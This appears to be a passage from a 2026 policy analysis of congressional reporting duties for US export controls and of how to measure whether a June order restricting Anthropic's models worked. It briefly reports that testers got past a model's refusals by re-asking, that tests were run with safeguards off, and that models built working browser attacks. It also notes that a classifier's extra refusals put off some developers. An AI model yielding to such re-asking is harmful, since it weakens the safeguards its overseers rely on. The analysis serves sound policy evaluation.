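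Congress was more suspicious of foreign policy controls. Under section 6 of the act, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Foreign policy controls* (2016), the president could impose one only after determining that it was likely to achieve its purpose, considering what buyers could get from other countries, and that negotiation could not do the same job. The president also had to find that:

- the control fit overall US policy toward the target country;
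- other countries' reactions would not make it ineffective or counterproductive;
- the harm to US exports, companies, workers and communities did not exceed the foreign policy benefit;
- the United States could enforce it.

The president had to send Congress these findings, and the basis for them, before the control took effect. The control expired after a year unless the president extended it with another report. An applicant who was refused a license had a right to know why, and to learn what changes would make the export acceptable or which officials could discuss them.

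Section 6 also required the commerce secretary to consider foreign availability if, after six months of trying, the government had not persuaded other countries to cooperate. If buyers could get enough comparable goods elsewhere to make refusing licenses pointless, the secretary had to approve otherwise valid applications for as long as that remained true.

Officials would have struggled to write such a report about the June letter. They would have had to explain how the letter could succeed when Anthropic's tests found the same ability in a Chinese model, and how Anthropic could enforce it by nationality without knowing its users' nationalities. But they might have avoided these questions by calling the letter a national security control. Section 6 also had no exception for emergencies, so requiring a report before the order would have delayed the order.

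The U.S. Code's *Annual report* (2014) reprints another part of the 1979 act, which required a yearly report on 20 subjects, including the effectiveness of foreign policy controls, decisions on foreign availability, and the number of appeals. If the United States controlled something that its allies did not, the president had to explain why and estimate the cost to American industries. ECRA's nine subjects do not explicitly include any of these. The closest is consistency with other countries' controls, but another government may leave a product uncontrolled because nobody there makes it.

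#### What became of it

The old test sometimes counted against a control. In talking points now in the Reagan Library, Reagan administration officials recommended letting controls on oil and gas equipment for the Soviet Union lapse "because they do not meet the criteria established by Congress". Their first reason was that the equipment was widely available from other countries. This was an internal argument, and the officials may have wanted to drop the controls anyway, but they could cite the criteria in support.

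The duty weakened after the act lapsed in 2001. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) continued to write the reports, but only as a matter of policy. Its *2013 Report on Foreign Policy-Based Export Controls* states that BIS was following section 6 "insofar as appropriate". That one document extended every foreign policy control for another year, from encryption software to police equipment.

In *Effects of Extending Foreign Policy-Based Export Controls Through 2018* (2017), BIS still invited the public to comment on how the controls were working, so that it could report the results to Congress. The following year Congress replaced the old act with ECRA and did not carry over the five tests or the yearly expiry. The newest report listed on a BIS web page that advertised a March 2024 conference was still *BIS Foreign Policy Report 2017*.

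### The bill on chip controls

In April 2026 Representatives Greg Stanton, a Democrat, and Darrell Issa, a Republican, introduced H.R. 8287, the *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026*. The bill would require a study of every US control on chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. Stanton told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that China's drive for self-reliance had accelerated since the controls began in 2022. His office's *Stanton-Led Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act Passes House Foreign Affairs Committee Unanimously* quotes him calling for a serious assessment of whether current policies are "truly effective".

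The bill gives the job to the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, who would coordinate with BIS and the Director of National Intelligence. The author would have 360 days. For each control, the report would have to state:

- what officials originally wanted it to achieve;
- how it affected China's military, chip industry and AI capabilities, including computing capacity and use of models;
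- how much revenue American companies lost, and whether Chinese or allied companies gained it;
- whether comparable products from China or US allies undermined it;
- whether it had achieved its purpose and still did.

The author would support these answers with figures "to the maximum extent practicable", then name the most successful controls and recommend improvements.

This is far more demanding than section 4824, mainly because the author must judge each control against its original purpose. Officials could not defend a rule meant to slow China's military by pointing to the number of smugglers they had caught. The question about lost revenue is also well chosen. China still gets the machine if a Dutch company makes a sale that an American one had to refuse, and if a Chinese company makes the sale, the control may also have helped to build a competitor.

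The bill assumes part of what the study is supposed to find out, by declaring that chip controls are "critical" and have already affected China's military modernization. It calls for a list of failed controls, but only those that also did disproportionate harm to American industry, so a useless control that did little harm could be left off. The report's author must consult chip companies, which know the market well but have an interest in selling to it. The bill also requires only one report, although a control that works in 2026 may no longer be useful by 2028.

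The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 on April 22, after adopting one of Stanton's amendments and rejecting another, according to its *4/22/2026 Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) shows that he offered the study in June as an amendment to the annual defense bill.

H.R. 8287 mentions AI models only as something China might use or build. The study it would require covers only hardware, not controls on American models. Members were already thinking about models, since at the same April meeting the committee approved another bill against foreign adversaries who extract the technical features of closed American models.

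### What officials can keep secret

| Reporting duty | Who receives the report | What can stay secret | Coverage of the June letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECRA annual report | Congress | A classified annex | Yes, in general terms |
| Public Law 119-34 | Two committees | Everything except totals | Only applications for listed companies in embargoed countries |
| Section 6 of the 1979 act | Congress, before the control began | Parts whose secrecy made the control more effective | Only if officials called it a foreign policy control |
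| H.R. 8287 | Three committees and the public | A classified annex | No |

H.R. 8287 has the best publication rule because it would require the State Department to post the main text of the report on its website. BIS also puts its annual reports online, but section 4824 requires only that the main text be unclassified.

A classified annex lets officials give Congress evidence that would help an adversary if published. It can also leave little of substance in the public version, because neither ECRA nor the bill limits what officials may move into the annex. The 1979 act had a better test, which let officials classify part of a report only "to the extent necessary" to make the control more effective. For the June letter, that test would have let officials classify instructions for an unfixed jailbreak, but not the number of customers who lost access or the names of the competing models that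 officials had tested.

### Why such reports fail

Agencies tend to report figures their computer systems already record. BIS wrote that penalties had risen 18-fold in 2025, to about $324 million. But a single settlement, with the software company Cadence Design Systems, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties. A year without a case that large would look like a sharp drop in enforcement, even if fewer companies were breaking the rules.

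License figures have a similar problem because approved goods may not be shipped. The chip approvals that Mast released are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so they do not show that China received any of the chips. BIS warned in 2013 that the values on its licenses might not match what exporters sent.

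The figures also exclude sales that went to other suppliers. In August 2026 the U.S.-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China, surveyed its members about delayed licenses. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026) reports that 82 percent of those with delays said a Chinese or other foreign supplier was ready to take the order. These companies want faster licenses, so they have a reason to exaggerate. BIS could check their answers against trade data, but section 4824 doesn't require it to.

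Reports also arrive too late to influence the decisions they describe. BIS's report for fiscal 2025 mentions an indictment from March 2026, so it missed its deadline by more than two months. A long government shutdown may explain part of the delay. But even a report published on time can come more than a year after a decision. If Commerce had restricted a model on October 1, 2026, the first day of fiscal 2027, it would not have to report the order until the end of 2027.

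The agency that imposes the controls also evaluates them. It opened its 2025 report by crediting "President Trump and Secretary Lutnick's Leadership" and accused the previous administration of "rubber-stamping" licenses. Its 2023 report opened with Secretary Gina Raimondo's thanks to President Biden. The statute requires Lutnick to tell Congress what his own letter to Anthropic achieved.

Outsiders are more critical of the bureau's recent work. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) found that BIS was processing licenses more slowly and engaging less with the public. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, also describes a department that engages less with industry. BIS reported answering 4,755 more inquiries than the year before, but companies may have asked more because they were getting less guidance in other ways.

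A control stays in force even if the report on it is late, empty or missing. Section 6 solved this by making the report a condition of the control, so officials had to report to Congress before they could keep a restriction in place. Under this rule, a useful control could end because someone missed a deadline.

Congress can instead pressure officials by restricting their office budgets. In its defense bill for fiscal 2026, it withheld a quarter of the travel budget of Defense Secretary Hegseth's office until the Pentagon delivered overdue material, including videos of strikes on suspected drug boats. A similar condition on Commerce Secretary Lutnick's office would leave the control in place while Congress waited for the report.

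## How to measure whether a model control worked

BIS can already tell Congress how many licenses it processed and how many smugglers it caught. Neither number shows whether a control kept a dangerous capability from anyone. To find that out, officials need to estimate what would have happened without the control. They cannot observe this counterfactual directly, but they can split the question into smaller ones, gather evidence on each, and say which answers are guesses.

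### From the order to less harm

A model control works through a series of steps. Officials issue an order, the provider complies, and the people the officials are worried about lose access. Those people then take longer to gain the capability and do less harm. Any of these steps can fail, so compliance alone is weak evidence that the control improved safety.

| Step | Evidence that it happened | How it can fail |
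|---|---|---|
| The provider complies | Access logs and checks on a sample of accounts | The provider misses some accounts |
| The intended target loses access | Activity on accounts the provider had linked to the target | The target uses someone else's account |
| The target gains the capability later | Tests of other models the target could use, and intelligence on its operations | Another model does the job |
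| The target does less harm | Records of attacks and of what defenders fixed in the extra time | Nobody uses the extra time |

There is unusually good evidence that Anthropic complied with the June order against it. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can add a line to a programmer's work naming the model that helped. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used these lines to follow 297 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub who had tried Fable 5 in its first three days. Of the code changes they proposed with Claude's help, 82 percent named Fable 5 during those three days and fewer than 1 percent did during the shutdown. Outsiders could therefore check Anthropic's compliance without access to its logs.

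But Lutnick had cited a rule about foreign military intelligence, so these developers were not the intended target. To show that the target lost access, officials would need to know whether hostile groups were using Fable 5 before June 12 and what they did afterward, which is hard to learn because spies hide their work. If no hostile group had used it yet, the order might still have prevented future use, but officials should describe that as a forecast, not a result.

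The last step also depends on defenders. The research group Epoch AI tested GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, on security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the model turned the fixes into working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Delaying an attacker's access to such a model by a week would protect Firefox users only if the update reached them within that week.

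A control can also help in ways other than delay. The classifier Anthropic trained during the June order still protected Fable 5 after the order ended. But officials could fairly claim credit only for the improvement over what Anthropic would have done if they had simply asked. David Sacks said that officials did ask and Anthropic refused, so an evaluator would need the record of that conversation.

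### How BIS measures effectiveness

BIS has a method for evaluating its controls. Kevin Coyne, who directs the bureau's Office of Technology Evaluation, explains in his conference slides, *Measuring Effectiveness and the Evidence Act*, that BIS developed it to comply with a 2018 law requiring federal agencies to plan how they will gather evidence about their policies.

The method has five steps. Reviewers determine whether the United States is acting alone or with other countries, whether the control aims to limit access or to promote it, and whether it has already taken effect. They then collect and analyze data, and choose among "implementation", "revision" and "no adjustments". These options do not include ending a control, unless that counts as a revision.

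Before a control takes effect, reviewers ask whether it covers the right technology, whether a foreign supplier could make the same thing, and how buyers might evade it. Afterward, they ask whether legal trade with the target stopped, how much of it moved to third countries or the black market, and what happened to American companies' market share. They also ask whether companies understood the rule and whether enough time has passed to judge it.

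BIS draws on its own license and enforcement records, US shipment data, surveys of companies, commercial trade databases, and public sources such as news articles. Coyne, for example, examined China's imports from Malaysia in a customs category that includes AI servers. Those imports rose from $33.6 million in November 2023, just after the United States tightened its chip controls, to $405 million in December 2024. News reports also described Chinese buyers getting restricted chips through Malaysian companies. These are good reasons to suspect smuggling, but they do not measure it, because the category includes other equipment, and legitimate manufacturers were expanding in Malaysia at the time.

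After BIS restricted cooling systems for quantum computers, US exports to China in the closest customs category fell by 31.8 percent. But that category covers parts for refrigerators and freezers, and Coyne wrote in the slides that it was too early to judge the control.

Even for physical goods, BIS lacks important data. Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official* reports on a 2025 talk by Matt Borman, who had recently left BIS after more than two decades. He said exporters use only about half of the licenses BIS approves, and the bureau still doesn't have complete information on what leaves other countries.

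With a hosted model, no country would have a shipment to record. BIS's questions about foreign suppliers, evasion and market share would still be useful, but its list of data sources does not mention account logs or tests of what a model can do. Most of BIS's examples also compare trade before and after a rule, which is a weak way to estimate what would have happened without the rule because trade changes for many other reasons.

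### What studies of chip controls have found

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, long enough for researchers to study the effects, but good studies of export controls are rare. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) notes that governments have used such controls for 75 years and "seldom" evaluated them rigorously. In a December 2024 report on the chip rules, the Government Accountability Office examined how the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote them and how companies complied, but not how the rules affected China.

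GAO explained that BIS made the 2022 rules enforceable before the public comment period ended so that buyers would have less time to stockpile. This choice affects any later study. When buyers stockpile, sales jump before a rule and drop after it, so a simple before-and-after comparison makes the rule look more effective than it was.

Borman thinks the chip controls have partly succeeded. He said that China had obtained some chips it should not have, but had not made them in its own factories, which suggests that the controls on chipmaking equipment were working. Borman helped run those controls, so he isn't a neutral judge, but others can check whether Chinese factories made the chips.

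Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, studied how Chinese programmers responded to major US policy announcements by comparing the number of "forks", or personal copies, of language-model projects on GitHub around those dates. Forks of projects associated with China rose by an average of 0.143 per project per week, or about one extra copy every seven weeks, compared with 0.012 for projects associated with the United States. The difference was largest around the export controls that directly limited computing power. After 2022, Chinese research also shifted toward ways of running AI on less computing power.

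If the controls caused this shift, they helped create the open-weight models that now make American models harder to control. But Jin and colleagues say only that the events and the shift are associated. A popular new model released in the same weeks could also have attracted programmers, and copying a project takes one click.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites two claims about the chip controls that appear to conflict but could both be true. A CSIS study of thirty firms found no harm to innovation, while a Brookings Institution article argues that the controls may have sped up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. A control can leave companies' research unharmed and still lead Chinese engineers to find more efficient methods.

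Another approach is to study the hardware itself. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) uses the performance limits in the rules to examine the gap that denying chips to a country might create. This shows what a perfectly enforced rule could achieve, but the actual gap depends on smuggling, rented computing power and Chinese chips.

Whether the chip controls worked therefore depends on what they were for. Borman's evidence is encouraging if officials wanted to stop Chinese factories from making the best chips. If they wanted to keep capable AI away from the Chinese military, it matters more that Chinese companies have published strong models anyone can download. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* concludes from the recent record and the Cold War, when Western countries jointly restricted sales to the Soviet bloc, that controls can slow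 a rival but not stop it.

Estimates of a control's cost can mislead too. The Foreign Service Journal attributes a fall in the American share of the commercial satellite market, from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005, to export controls. But Congress tightened those controls in a law for fiscal year 1999, so some of the fall may have happened before the change.

### Why models are harder to track than chips

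A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, and the chips are physical objects, so Epoch AI can estimate where they end up. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

Much of the data needed to evaluate a control is hidden. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a database that covered only 10 to 20 percent of China's AI computing power. The paper suggests that US controls may have made Chinese owners more secretive. If so, a control can make its own effects harder to measure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that chip controls assume officials can verify who uses a chip after its sale, notice when someone diverts it through another country, and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power online. The controls do not provide these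 abilities.

Model weights are harder to track than physical goods because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so an inventory check would not reveal the theft. A provider of hosted access has detailed logs but may not know who is behind an account. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so nobody could say exactly how many foreigners the June order affected.

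An evaluator of a model control should spend less effort counting copies of the restricted model and more testing what the target can do without it.

### Estimating the delay

The delay gained is how much later a rival obtains a capability than it would have without the control. If a hostile group gets a capability on October 1 and would otherwise have had it on September 1, the control gained 30 days. Intelligence agencies may learn the actual date, but someone has to estimate the date without the control.

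Officials should write down that estimate when they issue the order. Otherwise they will be tempted to choose it later, when they know which date makes the order look good.

The estimate needs adjusting for foreign availability and leakage. In June, foreign availability included OpenAI's models as well as Chinese ones, because the letter restricted only Anthropic. Leakage occurs when the target gets the restricted model anyway, for example through a false account or a friend with legal access.

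#### How far open-weight models trail

An open-weight model is the hardest substitute to control, because nobody can recall it. The time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones therefore limits how much delay a control can achieve.

Estimates of that lag vary. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index of general ability and found that on December 3 the leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026.

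Other tests show a larger gap. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and offers a partial explanation. Open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train for a test they have seen, so public tests may overstate their models' abilities.

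A control meant to prevent hacking should be judged by models' hacking ability, not their general ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks and had them attack simulated computer networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar gap using Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

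The most relevant result came in December, when AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Kimi, an open model, with Mythos 5, one of the two models Lutnick had restricted, on three new simulated networks. They performed about equally well, though neither completed the hardest network. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 on June 9, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights 148 days later. If the tests are a fair guide, even a permanent order starting on June 12 could have kept this level of ability from foreign hackers for only about 145 days.

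An evaluator should not assume that a control has no effect on when foreign models become available. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of training their models on Claude's answers. If Moonshot trained Kimi this way after July 1, a longer order might have delayed Kimi as well.

#### Choosing comparable models

On June 16, four days into the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Commerce Department's own testers at CAISI, found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, and well below that of the best American models.

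The assessment also shows how much the results depend on the choice of test. On a test of building attacks from known flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41, and Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had announced in April, scored 57. On a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent and Mythos Preview scored 66. Someone could therefore support or dispute the claim that Mythos Preview had no equal by choosing which test to cite.

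Safeguards complicate the comparison further. CAISI tested the American models' abilities with the providers' outer safeguards switched off, so ordinary users would get less help than the models gave in these tests. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again. A fair comparison is between what an attacker could get from the restricted model using the reported bypass and what the same attacker could get from an unrestricted model.

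Price also matters because an attacker can try a weaker model many times for the price of one attempt with a better one. A long attack on one of the simulated networks cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices.

### A worked example

Suppose officials restrict a hosted model for 18 days, as they did in June. The other numbers in this example are hypothetical. Officials think there is a 60 percent chance that the target can already get an equivalent capability elsewhere. If it cannot, they think there is a 25 percent chance that it will keep using the restricted model through a leak. The order delays the target only if there is no equivalent and no leak:

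Expected delay = (1 − 0.60) × (1 − 0.25) × 18 days = 0.4 × 0.75 × 18 days = 5.4 days

The answer is an average of two possible outcomes. There is a 30 percent chance that the order delays the target by the full 18 days, and a 70 percent chance that it achieves nothing. The calculation assumes that the target wanted to use the model from the first day. An order that ended in June would not delay a hacker who planned to start in August.

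The result changes a lot with the inputs:

| Chance of an equivalent elsewhere | Chance of leakage | Length of order | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% | 18 days | 5.4 days |
| 90% | 25% | 18 days | 1.4 days |
| 20% | 25% | 18 days | 10.8 days |
| 60% | 75% | 18 days | 1.8 days |
| 20% | 10% | 18 days | 13.0 days |

For a long order, officials must also account for equivalent models that appear while it is in force. If an open-weight equivalent appears 145 days into a 365-day order, the expected delay under the original percentages is at most 0.4 × 0.75 × 145 = 43.5 days, compared with 0.4 × 0.75 × 365 = 109.5 days if none appears. The last 220 days of the order would burden users heavily without further delaying anyone able to run the open model.

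Officials should repeat the calculation for each kind of target. A foreign intelligence service can set up convincing false accounts, so it is likely to get access despite the control. A teenager with a stolen credit card is easier to keep out. Officials who use one average for both may overstate the protection against the intelligence service, which is the more dangerous of the two.

The calculation also shows that the two sides disagreed in June about which capability was at issue. If it was only the one described in the Amazon report, then based on Anthropic's tests, the chance of an equivalent was near 100 percent and the expected delay was near zero. If it was the full abilities of Mythos 5, the chance would have been much lower, because no open-weight model matched those until the autumn. An effectiveness report would have to specify the capability before giving a number.

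### Setting the delay against lost access

In the example, the target loses an average of 5.4 days, while every legitimate user loses 18. For the order to be worthwhile, delaying the target by a day must be worth at least 18 ÷ 5.4, or about 3.3, times as much as a day of everyone else's access. If the chance of an equivalent is 90 percent, the figure rises to about 13. The order could still be worthwhile, since one attack on a hospital network can do more harm than millions of delayed programming tasks, but officials would have to defend that judgment openly.

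For some users, the loss may have been small. Hua compared the 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Comparing how the two groups changed removes the effect of events that affected everyone, such as a holiday. With access to Fable 5, the share of code changes that developers completed and accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher. The margin of error ran from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher, so the true effect could be zero. Most of the Fable 5 users had switched to Opus 4.8.

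Officials should be careful about treating this as proof that the order did little harm. Developers accepted about 93 percent of their changes before Fable 5 existed, so a better model had little room to raise the figure. In a sample of 2,019 changes, authors accepted 95 percent of their own changes, usually without anyone else's approval, so acceptance is a weak measure of quality. The developers had also used Fable 5 for only three days, too short a time to build a business on it. They could switch to Opus 4.8 because the order didn't cover it. An order covering every advanced American model would leave foreign users without that option.

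Some effects may also outlast an order. In the two weeks after access returned, 27 percent of the developers' changes named Fable 5, compared with 82 percent before. The developers may have decided they did not need the model, disliked the new classifier's extra refusals, or stopped trusting that the model would stay available. An evaluator could ask them which of these reasons applied.

A report on how a control affected researchers should include how many lost access, including the developer's own foreign staff, what work stopped, and whether fixing the flaw took longer as a result. The number of completed tasks is a poor measure of this effect.

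Security teams may have lost the most. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download something similar. For Mythos 5, that period lasted 148 days. Because of the June order, American organizations that regained access on June 26 lost 14 of those days, and any others that had been using the model lost at least 18. Unless the order delayed attackers by at least as long, it shortened those defenders' head start.

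### A template for the report

A useful effectiveness report would go beyond the counts that Congress already requires. Officials should write two versions for each order. They could finish the first within 30 days of the order, or when the order ends if that is sooner, and cover compliance, costs and the models available at the time. The second, about six months later, could use evidence that did not exist before. For the June order, a direct comparison between Mythos 5 and an open-weight equivalent became possible only in the autumn.

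The stated purpose should stay the same in both versions. If officials first said they wanted to stop foreign intelligence services from using a model, they should not later declare success because the company improved its classifier. They can report the improvement separately.

The report should give a confidence level for each important claim and explain the reason for it. "High confidence" might mean that two independent teams reproduced a test, while "low confidence" might mean that officials relied on one company's account. The report should also list mistakes, including harmless users the order blocked and hostile users it missed. Officials should compare their original forecasts with what happened, so that an agency that regularly overestimates the delay a control will cause can correct for it next time.

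Secrecy should cover particular facts, not whole parts of the report. The legal basis, for example, can always be public. Three months after the June order, the legal article *The Law of Stop* (2026) still called the order's legal basis "unstated", although a law firm had by then reported which provisions Lutnick cited. Neither the article's readers nor the law firm's had an official text.

| Part | What officials write | Public | Classified or confidential |
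|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The capability, the target and the harm they wanted to prevent | The capability and type of target | Names of particular groups |
| Legal basis | The statute, the regulation and any required findings | All of it | Nothing |
| Evidence and confidence | Who tested the model, what they found and how sure officials are | Findings and confidence levels | Unfixed techniques and intelligence sources |
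| Affected parties | How many users, employees, organizations and countries lost access | Totals, with the margin of error | Customers' names |
| Comparable models | Results of the same test on models the order does not reach | Models' names and scores | Test questions that would help attackers |
| Results | Evidence for each step from compliance to less harm, and a range for the delay | The range and the assumptions behind it | Intelligence on what the target did |
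| Costs by interest | Effects on speech, research, competition, foreign relations and security teams | Estimates for each interest | Diplomatic messages and companies' sales data |
| Errors | Harmless users blocked, hostile users missed and forecasts that proved wrong | Numbers and corrections | Gaps that attackers could still use |
| Alternatives | Narrower measures officials considered and why they rejected them | The options and main reasons | Reasons that reveal a source |
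| Decision | Whether to keep, change or end the control, and when to review it | The decision and full public reasons | Only evidence that needs protection |

The decision should follow from the other entries. Officials should keep a control if the delay, even cautiously estimated, justifies the burden and no narrower measure would work as well. They should change it if most of the benefit comes from one part, such as blocking accounts that hide their location. They should end it if the target can get the same help elsewhere or if the developer has fixed the flaw. If the June order had still been in force when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, officials would have had to redo the row on comparable models and find a new reason to keep blocking a hospital in Toronto.
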